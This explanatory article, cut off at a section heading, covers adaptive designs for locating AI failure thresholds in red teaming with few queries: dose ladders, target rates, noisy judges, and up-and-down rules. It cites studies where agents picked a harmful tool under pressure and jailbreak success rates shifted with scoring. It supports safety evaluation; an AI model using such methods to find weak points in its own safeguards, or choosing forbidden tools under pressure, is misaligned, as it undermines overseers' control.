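# Adaptive experimental designs for locating AI failure thresholds with few red-team queries

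## What a failure threshold is and why few trials make it hard to find

Red teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by trying to make it fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, describes it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the system's developers. Much of this work tests whether a model can fail at all. A red team may also want to find a failure threshold, which is the amount of some factor needed to make a normally safe model behave unsafely. The factor might be the length of a conversation, the amount of extra text around a request, or the strength of the conflict between two instructions. Toxicologists study the same kind of threshold for poisons, and hearing researchers for faint sounds. In their experiments, as in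 red teaming, each observation takes considerable resources and yields only a yes or a no. Statisticians have been developing designs for such experiments since at least the 1940s.

### Trials and the query budget

A trial is one run of the model on one input. A judge, either a person or another model, scores the run as a failure or not. The query budget is the number of trials the red team can run. With short prompts, a cheap model and an automatic judge, the budget may be thousands of trials. It is smaller when trials need experts, long runs or careful scoring.

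Red-teaming is taking more expert time, at least for some models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, finding a general way past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort as it did for a system released six months earlier. Long agent runs are slow and expensive even without an expert. *Mid-Harness* (2026), a study of agents that work in a command-line terminal, reports median execution times of 7.2 and 10.5 minutes per task on two benchmarks, with the slowest task averaging an hour. Because of the expense, the study was limited to three runs per task. In *FutureSim* (2026), one long simulation cost about $50 with one model and $150 with another, so thirty runs would cost between $1,500 and $4,500. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of running one agent through a benchmark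 once at several hundred dollars for a cheap benchmark and more than $2,200 for an expensive one.

Someone then has to score the results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes the cost and time of annotation as a major bottleneck and notes that practitioners often work with 10 to 50 cases.

### Dose, failure curve and threshold

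The dose is the level of the input variable that the red team raises to put pressure on the model. The ladder is a fixed, ordered set of doses. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents two tools for the same job, warned them against the harmful one, and made the safe one return errors. They then raised the operational pressure, which served as the dose, for example by tightening deadlines or cutting resources. The agents chose the harmful tool more often as the pressure grew, at a rate that differed from model to model.

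The failure curve gives the probability of failure at each dose. The team chooses a target rate, such as a 30% probability of failure, and the failure threshold is the dose at which the curve reaches that rate. Without a target rate, "threshold" has no fixed meaning, because a model may fail occasionally at doses far below the one at which it fails often.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured a threshold of this form for instruction load. He gave GPT-4o mini a list of word-replacement rules and measured how many it could handle before its share of correct replacements fell to a set level. The share fell to 95% at about 37 or 38 rules. This estimate is based on 2,958 requests and 642,430 scored replacements, far more than most red teams could pay for if every trial were an agent run.

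Inputs also differ in difficulty, so a threshold depends on the set of inputs as well as the model. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) compares such thresholds to the half-effect dose in pharmacology and explains how variation in difficulty affects them. At a success level of 50%, this variation does not change the threshold. Above 50%, the more difficulty varies, the easier the typical input must be to maintain the same overall success rate. A target failure rate of 30% is a success level of 70%, so a team that pools varied inputs will reach its threshold at a lower dose than a team that tests only an input of median difficulty.

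The ladder is useful only if the failure rate rises along it, and teams have to check that. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of additional context. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from near 80%. If failure means not refusing, the added context made failure less common for GPT-4.1-nano and more common for Grok 4 Fast. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found a more consistent rise when it tested a model instructed to avoid a particular word. It defined pressure as the probability that the model would have produced the word without the instruction, and violations rose almost steadily with pressure over 40,000 samples. A fitted logistic curve matched the average rates in five bands of pressure well (R² of 0.93) but predicted single outcomes poorly (pseudo-R²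 of 0.165), and a red team with a small budget has only a handful of single outcomes to work with.

### Two neighbouring tasks

Locating a threshold is a different task from finding as many failures as possible. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive loop for finding failures, which first covers a list of risk categories and then runs more rounds on the categories that have produced failures. The loop found more failures than a replay of fixed prompts for every system that had a baseline for comparison. A dose at which nearly every trial fails is ideal for that purpose, but a long run of failures at the highest doses shows only that the threshold is somewhere below them.

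What counts as one trial can also differ. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial of a campaign, not a hundred trials. In a threshold search, by contrast, earlier results decide only the dose of the next run. If the model carries no state from one run to the next, each run is a separate trial at its dose.

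Estimating an average failure rate is also a separate task, because the average depends on the mix of inputs that users send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a representative sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and used the share of bad responses to forecast misbehaviour after release. Their analyses covered about 1.3 million conversations. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, but one behaviour predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 occurred at 35.2 per 100,000.

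Adaptive results cannot replace such a sample. Zhou and colleagues point out that a tester who seeks out difficult cases learns nothing reliable about average performance. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) adds that even for a single input, finding one failure does not establish how often it occurs. A threshold search avoids the first problem because it concerns failure at particular doses. Choosing to run more trials at level 5 gives the team more information about that level but does not change the failure probability there.

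### A constructed example

The example below uses invented numbers and will serve as the test case for the methods in later sections. The ladder has eight doses, numbered 1 to 8, with true failure probabilities of 0.014, 0.033, 0.073, 0.155, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.845. The target rate is 0.30, so the failure threshold is dose 5. The budget is 30 trials. The red team knows the doses, the target rate and the budget, but not the failure probabilities or the threshold.

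These probabilities lie on a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve with the formula

$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(d-\mu)}}$$

where $d$ is the dose. The midpoint $\mu$ is the dose with a failure probability of one half, here 6. The slope $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve climbs, here 0.847 per level. Each step up the ladder multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{0.847}$, or about 2.33: the odds are 3 to 7 at level 5, even at level 6 and 7 to 3 at level 7. Solving the formula for the dose at target rate $p^*$ gives the threshold:

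$$d^* = \mu + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = 6 + \frac{\ln(0.3/0.7)}{0.847} = 5$$

Assuming a logistic form suits behaviour that changes smoothly, but a sudden jump requires a different model. The numbering of the levels also matters because slope and distance depend on the chosen dose scale.

Even with the curve fixed, results scatter. If a dose has failure probability $p$, the number of failures in $n$ independent trials follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of exactly $k$ failures is

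$$\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

With a true failure rate of 30% at level 5, four trials produce no failures 24% of the time, one failure 41% of the time, two 26% of the time, and three or four the remaining 8%. The observed rate can't equal 30% because four trials only give multiples of 25%. If there are no failures in four trials, the exact binomial upper bound on the failure rate is 53% at 95% confidence.

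Results from real models vary in the same way. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts twenty times each on four small open models, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different verdicts across runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single sample matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time, but the model consistently refused most of those prompts. A single run is less reliable near a threshold. If the true failure rate is 30%, it disagrees with the more common outcome three times in ten.

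The binomial formula also requires the trials to be independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses the same model for repeated runs of one prompt and calls it a practical approximation. Shared conditions on the provider's servers, for example, could make runs resemble one another, which would make the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives. The calculations here don't account for this dependence or for errors by the judge.

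### What an even spread gives

The obvious plan is to divide the budget evenly: three trials each at levels 1 and 8, four at each of the others.

| Level | True failure probability | Trials | Chance of seeing no failure | Information per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 3 | 96% | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 4 | 87% | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 4 | 74% | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.155 | 4 | 51% | 0.094 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 4 | 24% | 0.151 |
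| 6 | 0.50 | 4 | 6% | 0.179 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 4 | 1% | 0.151 |
| 8 | 0.845 | 3 | under 1% | 0.094 |

Suppose the team then names the lowest level with an observed failure rate of at least 30%. By exact calculation, it names level 5 in only 28% of repetitions. It names level 6 in 37% and level 7 or 8 in another 17%. In the remaining 18%, it names a level below 5 because of one or two chance failures there. Level 4 shows at least as many failures as level 5 in 47% of repetitions, although its true failure rate is about half as high.

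One more result adds little evidence about a dose's failure rate. If the rate could be either 30% or 15.5%, the true rates of levels 5 and 4, a failure favours the higher rate by 0.30/0.155, or about 1.9 to 1, and a safe run favours the lower rate by 0.845/0.70, or about 1.2 to 1.

The crude rule causes part of the trouble because it judges each level on its own three or four trials. Fitting a logistic curve pools all 30 results, and the last column of the table shows how much each trial can contribute.

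### The best that 30 trials can do

Write $y = 1$ for a failure and $y = 0$ for a safe run. The log-likelihood of one trial is $y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$. Shifting the midpoint by a small amount changes $p$ at the rate $-\beta p(1-p)$, so the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $\mu$ simplifies to $-\beta(y-p)$. The variance of that derivative is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how sharply an observation pins down a parameter:

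$$I = \beta^2 p(1-p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, where the outcome is hardest to predict. A trial at level 6 carries $0.717 \times 0.25 = 0.179$ units, about 18 times as much as a trial at level 1, where the result is easy to predict.

Information adds up over independent trials, and the standard error of an unbiased estimate is at least one over the square root of the total. Thirty trials at level 6 provide 5.38 units of information, so the smallest possible standard error is about 0.43 levels. When the slope is known, the threshold is a fixed distance from the midpoint and has the same standard error. Reaching this minimum requires the right slope and the best dose from the first trial onwards. Even then, a 95% interval extends about 0.84 levels to either side, and by the normal approximation the estimate falls within half a level of the truth about 75% of the time.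 Halving the standard error would take 120 trials.

If the slope is known, the even spread provides 2.90 units of information, for a standard error of 0.59. Sixteen trials at level 6 would give about the same precision. Most of the waste is at levels 1 to 3, which take 11 of the 30 trials and provide 11% of the information. If the team has to estimate the slope too, the large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.62, which is probably too low for a sample this small.

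If the slope is unknown, thirty trials at level 6 would show that the model fails about half the time at that dose, but not how many levels lower the failure rate drops to 30%. That distance is one level with the true slope, but would be two with half that slope. Running the trials at level 5 instead makes the threshold estimate depend much less on the slope, but slightly raises the standard error, to 0.47 if the slope is known.

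The team cannot plan to run its trials at level 5 or 6, because the experiment is meant to find those levels. An adaptive design is a rule that chooses the next dose from the results so far. It can raise the dose after a few safe runs at low doses and lower it after several failures, so that more of the trials are at doses with mixed outcomes. The early trials still go partly to finding those doses, and a run of lucky or unlucky results can lead the search to the wrong doses with few trials left to correct it.

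## Choosing the dose scale, the target rate and the scoring rule

Before the first trial, the team has to decide what counts as a dose, which failure rate marks the threshold, which prompts to use, who scores the responses and what uses up the budget. If any of these changes midway, the early results no longer describe the same failure curve as the late ones.

### A dose that can be measured and ordered

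Some doses, such as the number of tokens added around a request, are easy to measure. Others, such as the strength of a conflicting instruction, need a scale. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, built several scales for school mathematics problems. A language model rewrote 100 problems in seven ways, which Golsefid calls families: paraphrase, typing noise, changed formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding, conflicting instructions, and changes that leave the question with no answer. Each family has five levels. Of the 5,673 candidate tests, 4,473 passed automatic checks, and four models answered each test that passed.

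The generator did not always produce the severity that Golsefid requested, so a text requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 was recorded as level 2. For most families, the measure is the share of the character sequence that changed. For conflicting instructions, it is a five-step score of how explicit the conflict is. A red team can write and measure inputs in the same way without running the model under test. It should measure each input before the trial, because the design depends on the dose actually tested. The measure may still be a poor guide to pressure, because reformatting a whole problem changes many characters and may not make it any harder.

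The family of unanswerable questions also has five levels, but they are five kinds of question, such as missing information or an impossible premise, and Golsefid says they are not a dose. They still affect the pooled results. Across all families, accuracy declined gently up to level 4 and then dropped at level 5, which contains the impossible premises. At that level, o4-mini scored 0.65 against a baseline of 0.98. Anyone who read the pooled curve as a response to rising pressure would find a sharp threshold that came mostly from the numbering of the categories.

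Even when the levels have a natural order, the distances between them may mean nothing. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested five models as doctors interviewing a simulated patient, in 7,225 dialogues. The patient could be difficult in five ways, each with a moderate and an extreme level. When the patient misunderstood or denied the illness, mean diagnostic accuracy fell by 5.9 points at the moderate level and 10.3 at the extreme one. When the patient's account was unreliable, it fell by 3.1 points for occasional contradictions and 22.4 for invented symptoms. Luo and colleagues call the second pattern a threshold effect. It could equally be a smooth curve on which going from occasional contradictions to invented symptoms is a much bigger step, and two levels are too few to tell which is true.

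A judge model also checked whether the patient followed the script. In a sample of 100 dialogues, it found the intended behaviour fully present in 94.3% and no unintended difficulty in any. This check matters whenever another model delivers the dose, because if the patient is less difficult than intended, a low-dose trial is recorded as a high-dose one.

For a dose with real units, the team still has to choose the spacing between levels. Suppose the dose is added context, with eight levels from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Equal steps put the second level at about 19,000 tokens, so a threshold at 8,000 falls between the first two levels. Doubling the dose at each level gives 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and so on, which suits a factor whose effect depends on proportional change. The choice of spacing also sets the scale on which a fitted curve is assumed to be S-shaped.

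Varying two factors at once can leave some doses with no clear order. In *Is more better?*, Brock, Homer and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in cancer trials of drug combinations, where 10 mg of drug A with 20 mg of drug B is neither a higher nor a lower dose than 20 mg of A with 10 mg of B. They split such doses into series that could be ordered. A red team that tests both context length and instruction conflict can do the same by holding one fixed in each series while raising the other.

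### Absolute and relative targets

An absolute target is a failure rate such as 30%. A relative target allows for failures that occur without any pressure. Toxicologists often use extra risk, which is the rise in the failure rate as a share of the cases that would otherwise have been safe. With $p_0$ for the failure rate at baseline,

$$\text{extra risk}(d) = \frac{p(d)-p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Golsefid's summary measure, the Collapse Point, is also relative. It is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own baseline. Writing accuracy as $1-p$, the condition is $1-p(d) < 0.8(1-p_0)$, which rearranges to an extra risk above 20%. This corresponds to a failure rate above about 22% for o4-mini, which has a baseline accuracy of 0.980, and above 42% for phi4-mini, which has a baseline of 0.723. Models with the same Collapse Point can therefore have very different failure rates at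 that level. A relative measure is reasonable for assessing how much risk a stressor adds, but a team deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy usually cares about the absolute rate.

A relative target also requires an estimate of the baseline failure rate. Golsefid used 300 baseline runs per model. A red team with 30 trials might use five for the baseline, and if all five are safe, the baseline failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. If a model almost never fails without pressure, relative and absolute targets are nearly the same, and an absolute target saves the baseline trials.

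Low target failure rates require more trials. On the logistic curve, a trial run exactly at the threshold gives information proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the target rate, so a 10% target needs about 2.3 times as many trials as a 30% target for the same precision. Thirty trials are too few for a 1% target. Even if all 30 were run at a single dose and were safe, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate there would be 9.5%.

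### What toxicology learned about reporting a tested level

The Collapse Point is always one of the levels tested. So is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), which toxicologists long relied on. The NOAEL is the highest tested dose at which harm is not significantly more common than in a control group. One well-known weakness is that it can only take values the experimenter happened to test. Another is that a small study tends to give a high, reassuring NOAEL because it lacks the power to detect harm.

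The constructed example shows how strong the second effect is. Suppose a team compares each level with an equal number of unpressured runs, none of which fails, and tests for a difference with a one-sided Fisher test at the 5% level. With ten runs per level, a significant result requires four failures, and level 5, whose true failure rate is 30%, is wrongly judged harmless 65% of the time. With fifty runs per level, five failures are enough, so level 5 is almost never judged harmless, and level 4 is judged harmless only 10% of the time.

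Regulators have largely moved to the benchmark dose, the dose at which a fitted curve reaches a chosen response. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) recommends always reporting the dose for 10% extra risk, partly because 10% is near the limit of what most animal cancer studies can detect. It stresses that this is a standard for reporting, not a default for every decision. Reports also give the estimate's lower confidence limit, which is low for a small study, so poor data no longer look reassuring. The agency kept the NOAEL for data that no model fits.

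The European Food Safety Authority issued benchmark-dose guidance in 2009 and added model averaging in 2017 so that the result would depend less on the choice of a single curve. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) reconfirmed the preference for the benchmark dose and recommended Bayesian methods. It measures uncertainty by the ratio of the upper to the lower bound on the benchmark dose.

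The failure threshold as defined here is a benchmark dose. The Collapse Point is closer to the NOAEL and, like the NOAEL, depends on the spacing of the tested doses. In the constructed example, with a baseline failure rate of zero, the curve crosses 20% at a dose of 4.4. The true Collapse Point is level 5 on the full ladder, but level 6 for the same model if the team tests only the even levels.

It also depends on sample size, but in the opposite direction. The rule uses no significance test and stops at the first level that crosses the line, so chance failures at low doses lower its estimate. The table gives the results for the full ladder with different numbers of trials per level.

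| Trials per level | Reported below level 5 | Reported at level 5 | Reported above level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| 20 | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| 100 | 9% | 90% | under 2% |

Golsefid's families average between 78 and 164 tests per level, so most of the reported Collapse Points are probably sound where accuracy fell well below the cutoff. They are reported without intervals, though, so readers can't tell which results were close to it. Conflicting instructions brought every model to its Collapse Point, and the contrast between GPT-4o mini at level 2 and o4-mini at level 5 looks robust. A red team with four trials per level should not use the rule. Fitting a curve avoids both problems but requires assuming the curve's shape, and EPA's advice to have one or more doses near the target response applies equally to red teams.

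### Checking that failure rises with dose

A curve that rises and then falls can cross the target rate twice, and a search that moves up after safe runs and down after failures may settle on either crossing or wander between them. Most dose-finding methods assume that the curve is monotonic, meaning that it never falls as the dose increases. Brock and colleagues tested this assumption on cancer trial results published in 115 papers. Toxicity generally rose with dose, but they found very little evidence that the drug's benefit did. Researchers therefore need to establish separately for each outcome whether it is monotonic.

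There is reason to doubt that failures always become more likely as the red-team dose rises. In experiments by Hadeliya and colleagues, added context made one model refuse more and another refuse less. In *MedDialBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed 77.6% of cases correctly with a cooperative patient and 84.7% with a vague one. The difference is six cases out of 85 and may be due to chance, but it is no sign of a decline. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) ran 15 automated adversarial conversations of up to ten rounds. In those that never produced a failure, the models' responses varied in the first three rounds and settled into refusal by rounds 6 to 10.

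A direct check compares the two ends of the ladder. In the constructed example, a one-sided Fisher test with five trials at level 1 and five at level 8 detects a rise at the 5% significance level about 80% of the time. This uses a third of the trial budget and would miss a dip in the middle. Comparing neighbouring levels takes far more trials, roughly 100 at each level to distinguish the 15.5% failure rate at level 4 from the 30% at level 5 with 80% power. A reversal between neighbours in a small sample is weak evidence of a real one, as the even spread of 30 trials showed.

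Most of the evidence for monotonicity therefore has to come from outside the query budget. The team can look at earlier results for the same model on a similar ladder, or run many automatically scored trials of a milder behaviour under the same pressure. Results from other models are weaker evidence because models can respond to the same dose in opposite directions.

If the observed rates are slightly out of order and the team has good reason to expect failures to rise with dose, isotonic regression can smooth them. It replaces neighbouring rates that are out of order with their pooled average, so one failure in four at level 4 and none in four at level 5 become one in eight at both. If the reversal looks real, smoothing would hide it. Instead, the team can limit the ladder to the range where failure rises, or look for a second factor that changes with the dose. If neither works, it can drop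 the single threshold and report failure rates at a few chosen doses.

A curve may also level off before it reaches the target. If the failure rate never exceeds 25%, there is no 30% threshold, but a fitted logistic curve will still produce one by extrapolation because it always approaches 100%. For this reason, Brock and colleagues fitted an Emax model, whose upper limit is estimated from the data. Some of their datasets had fewer than ten patients, and the maximum-likelihood fit failed in several cases. Bayesian fits, which add a little prior information, worked every time. When the team has no evidence that the target rate is reachable, a few trials at the top of the ladder are a useful precaution.

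### Prompts with different thresholds

When prompts differ in difficulty, the pooled failure curve can be much shallower than any single prompt's curve. This happens, for example, when a team pools three prompts with midpoints at levels 4, 6 and 8, each with a steep slope of 3 per level.

| Level | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
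| 5 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 33% |
| 6 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 7 | 100% | 95% | 5% | 67% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |

Each prompt's failure rate rises from 5% to 95% within two levels, while the average rate takes four levels to rise from 17% to 83%. The average reaches 30% at about level 4.7, where prompt A fails 89% of the time and prompt B 2%, so the pooled threshold doesn't match either prompt's own threshold.

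With many prompts there is a convenient approximation. If every prompt has slope $\beta$ and the midpoints follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average is close to a logistic curve with slope

$$\beta_{\text{pooled}} \approx \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1+0.346\,\beta^2\sigma^2}}$$

For $\beta = 3$ and $\sigma = 1.9$, the pooled slope is about 0.85, the same as in the constructed example. A curve this gentle could come from a single prompt whose outcome is uncertain over a wide range of doses, or from a collection of prompts that each switch abruptly at different doses. With one run per prompt, the data would look the same in both cases.

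Running each prompt more than once can distinguish these cases. If every prompt fails 30% of the time at level 5, two runs of the same prompt disagree 42% of the time. If 30% of prompts always fail there and the rest never do, two runs never disagree. In the first case, ten prompts run twice each would show no disagreement only 0.4% of the time. This test takes 20 trials, so it suits a pilot study or a larger budget. The result affects what a developer should do, since a few vulnerable prompts may have something in common that can be fixed.

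Fixing the prompt is the right choice when the question is about one scenario, or when the team wants to compare two versions of a model. It also makes the search easier. A trial at the midpoint carries 12.5 times as much information with a slope of 3 as with a slope of 0.847. However, the result applies only to that prompt.

If the team wants a threshold for a whole class of requests, it should draw a new prompt at random for each trial from a list fixed in advance. Each trial is then an independent draw from the pooled curve. Randomisation also keeps difficulty from varying with dose, which would happen if a tester saved the most promising prompts for the highest levels. Luo and colleagues removed that risk by running the same 85 cases in every condition. In Golsefid's study, the problems at each level depended on which rewritten versions passed the checks, so the mix may differ between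 levels.

A random-effects model estimates the spread of thresholds along with their centre. Each prompt $i$ has its own shift $u_i$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and its log-odds of failure are $\beta(d-\mu-u_i)$. To estimate $\sigma$, the team needs a fair number of prompts, each run repeatedly near its own threshold. Thirty trials on ten prompts give three runs per prompt, which is too few for a stable estimate without a strong prior. The team also has to say whether it reports the threshold of a typical prompt or the pooled threshold, since the two differ at a 30% target.

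### Judges that make mistakes

Let $p$ be the true failure rate at some dose. The judge's sensitivity $s$ is the probability that it flags a real failure, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the probability that it flags a safe response. Flagged responses come from two groups: real failures that the judge catches, a share $sp$ of all trials, and safe responses that it flags by mistake, a share $f(1-p)$. The observed rate $q$ is their sum:

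$$q = sp + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction $p = (q-f)/(s-f)$, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) calls the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the epidemiologists who published it in 1978.

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, an observed failure rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of $0.2/0.8 = 25\%$. In the constructed example, this moves the apparent 30% threshold from level 5 to level 4.7, a small error. The error is much larger for a 10% target. The judge flags 10% of responses even if the model never fails, so the observed rate is above the target at every dose and the search ends at the lowest level, although the true 10% threshold is at level 3.4.

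The judge's errors also reduce the information from each trial, and no later correction can recover it. At level 5, a trial scored by this judge provides 60% as much information as a perfectly scored one, so 30 trials provide about as much as 18 perfectly scored trials.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. If people have labelled $m_1$ real failures and $m_0$ safe responses to calibrate it, the variance of the corrected rate from $n$ trials is approximately

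$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2}$$

Ten trials at one dose with an observed rate of 30% give an uncorrected standard error of 14 points. Dividing by $s-f$ to correct for the judge's errors raises it to 18, and estimating the judge's error rates from only 20 responses of each kind raises it to 19. With so few trials, the judge's errors add more to the standard error than the uncertainty about their rates does. This changes with large test sets. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with a somewhat worse judge and unlimited test responses, an interval narrower than 10 points still takes about 200 labelled examples.

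At low observed rates, the correction can give a negative failure rate. This happens when the judge flags fewer responses than expected from its false-positive rate alone, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had only three labelled examples for estimating one of the error rates, and three of its four corrected results were below zero. The formula is also unstable when $s$ and $f$ are close together, because it then divides by a number near zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). An interval that accurately reflects the uncertainty is sometimes too wide to use. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected a difference between two conditions and got a range from −0.146 to +0.197.

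For a threshold search, the greater danger is a judge whose errors change with the dose. In the audit of recommender systems, the judge's error rate ranged from 0.023 on one product catalogue to 0.218 on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes systematic failures of safety judges when test conditions shift. Long contexts and muddled conversations could well cause such failures. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5% at every dose, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 but a false-positive rate that climbs from 2% at the lowest dose to 30% at the highest. The observed failure rate then rises from 6% to 33%, and the team reports a threshold created entirely by the judge's errors. A calibration set drawn from one dose would not reveal this, so the labelled examples should cover the full range of doses.

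Owiredu-Ashley measured agreement among three models that scored each response from 1 (a hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Two judges gave identical scores in 41% to 60% of rounds, depending on the pair. Disagreement over exact scores matters less for a yes-or-no outcome. A conversation counted as a failure when the median score was at least 4 and at least two judges gave 4 or more, and the judges were unanimous on all four failures. In *ADVERSA*, the shorter version, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues explain that most disagreements were between a hard and a soft refusal, both of which are safe. A team that drew the line at 3, partial compliance, would depend on finer distinctions. Four failures is also a very small sample, and judges that agree may share the same mistake.

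The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate of an attack. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated red-teaming methods under each method's own judge and under a rule that three judges must all agree. On GPT-5, the stricter rule lowered one method's success rate from 71.1% to 12.0% and another's only from 24.1% to 19.0%. The scoring rule is likely to affect a failure threshold too, so the threshold's definition should include it.

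For 30 trials, the simplest remedy is to have a person read every response, which takes far fewer labels than calibrating an automatic judge well. The reader should follow a written rule and, as far as the transcript allows, should not know the dose. Having two people score the same subset will show how often readers disagree. If human scoring is slow, an automatic judge's scores can still be used to choose the next dose, provided the final estimate uses the human scores.

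### The unit of budget and the model version

A budget of 30 can mean 30 scored conversations or 30 calls to the model, and one long conversation may contain ten calls. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair ASR* for counting calls to the model under test, because every method makes them and an outsider can observe them. They count each generated response as one call, even when several arrive in a batch, and tally calls to helper models separately. The size of the budget changed their conclusions. Of two automated methods tested on the same model, one led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls but trailed by 91.5% to 96.0% after a hundred.

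In *MT-JailBench*, when Zhang and colleagues cut the limit from 50 interactions to 10 and restricted retries, one method's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, while another's barely changed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of red-teaming success rates use rates that measure different things. Retries are a common cause. If a trial allows five independent attempts and counts any failure among them, a 30% failure rate per attempt becomes 83% per trial.

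In a threshold search, the statistical unit should remain the trial, but the team should also record each trial's calls and cost. This matters most when higher doses cost more, as they do when the dose is conversation length. If the intended input never reaches the model being tested, the team should treat the run as missing data and repeat it rather than score it as safe. In *ADVERSA*, the attacking model declined to write a prompt in three rounds of the conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those rounds used up turns without testing anything, which made Gemini look more resistant.

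The system being tested must also stay the same throughout. A hosted system includes filters and monitors that its provider can change without notice, and Zhang and colleagues caution that results for proprietary models may reflect these safeguards as well as the model. Testing can itself cause a change, since repeated adversarial queries may lead to warnings, restrictions or suspension of the account, as He and colleagues note. If a new filter halved every failure rate in the constructed example, the 30% threshold would move from level 5 to about level 6.5. Such changes are especially a problem for an adaptive search because the dose tends to change over time. When later trials are mostly at higher doses, a safeguard added midway can make the curve appear to flatten.

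Control trials are little help with so few queries. Five runs at level 6 at the start and five at the end would detect a fall in the failure rate from 50% to 25% only about 6% of the time. It is better to prevent changes during the test by requesting a dated model version where the provider offers one, fixing the system prompt and sampling settings, arranging permission for the test and finishing it quickly. Running a set of harmless prompts with stable, easily compared answers at the start and end takes little effort and can reveal some changes of model, but not a filter that responds only to harmful requests. If the version changes, the team should analyse the trials before and after the change separately or start again.

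## Simple rules that move up and down the ladder

In the simplest adaptive designs, the last result or last few results determine the next dose. These designs need no statistical model during the run, so a tester can follow one from a written card. If the team fits a curve, it does so at the end, when estimating the threshold.

### The up-and-down rule

W. J. Dixon and A. M. Mood published the original up-and-down rule in 1948. The tester moves up one level after a safe run and down one level after a failure. If a step would leave the ladder, the tester repeats the same level. Engineers still use the rule to measure how sensitive explosives are to shock, and researchers who study the senses use variants of it.

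At a dose with failure probability $p$, the next step is down with probability $p$ and up with probability $1-p$. Upward steps are therefore more likely below the 50% dose and downward steps above it, so the trials gather around that dose. Oron (2007), in *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem*, works out how tightly they gather. Over a long run, there must be as many steps from level $u$ up to level $u+1$ as there are back down. If $\pi_u$ is the share of trials at level $u$, then

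$$\pi_u(1-p_u) = \pi_{u+1}\,p_{u+1}$$

In the constructed example, level 6 gets $0.70/0.50 = 1.4$ times as many trials as level 5, and level 7 gets $0.50/0.70 = 0.71$ times as many as level 6. Level 6, where the failure rate is 50%, therefore gets the most trials. The average dose settles at 5.95, so a team that reported this average as the 30% threshold would overestimate the threshold by almost a full level.

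One misleading result does little lasting damage because the rule can return to any level, whereas bisection permanently discards half of the remaining range after each result.

### Aiming below 50%

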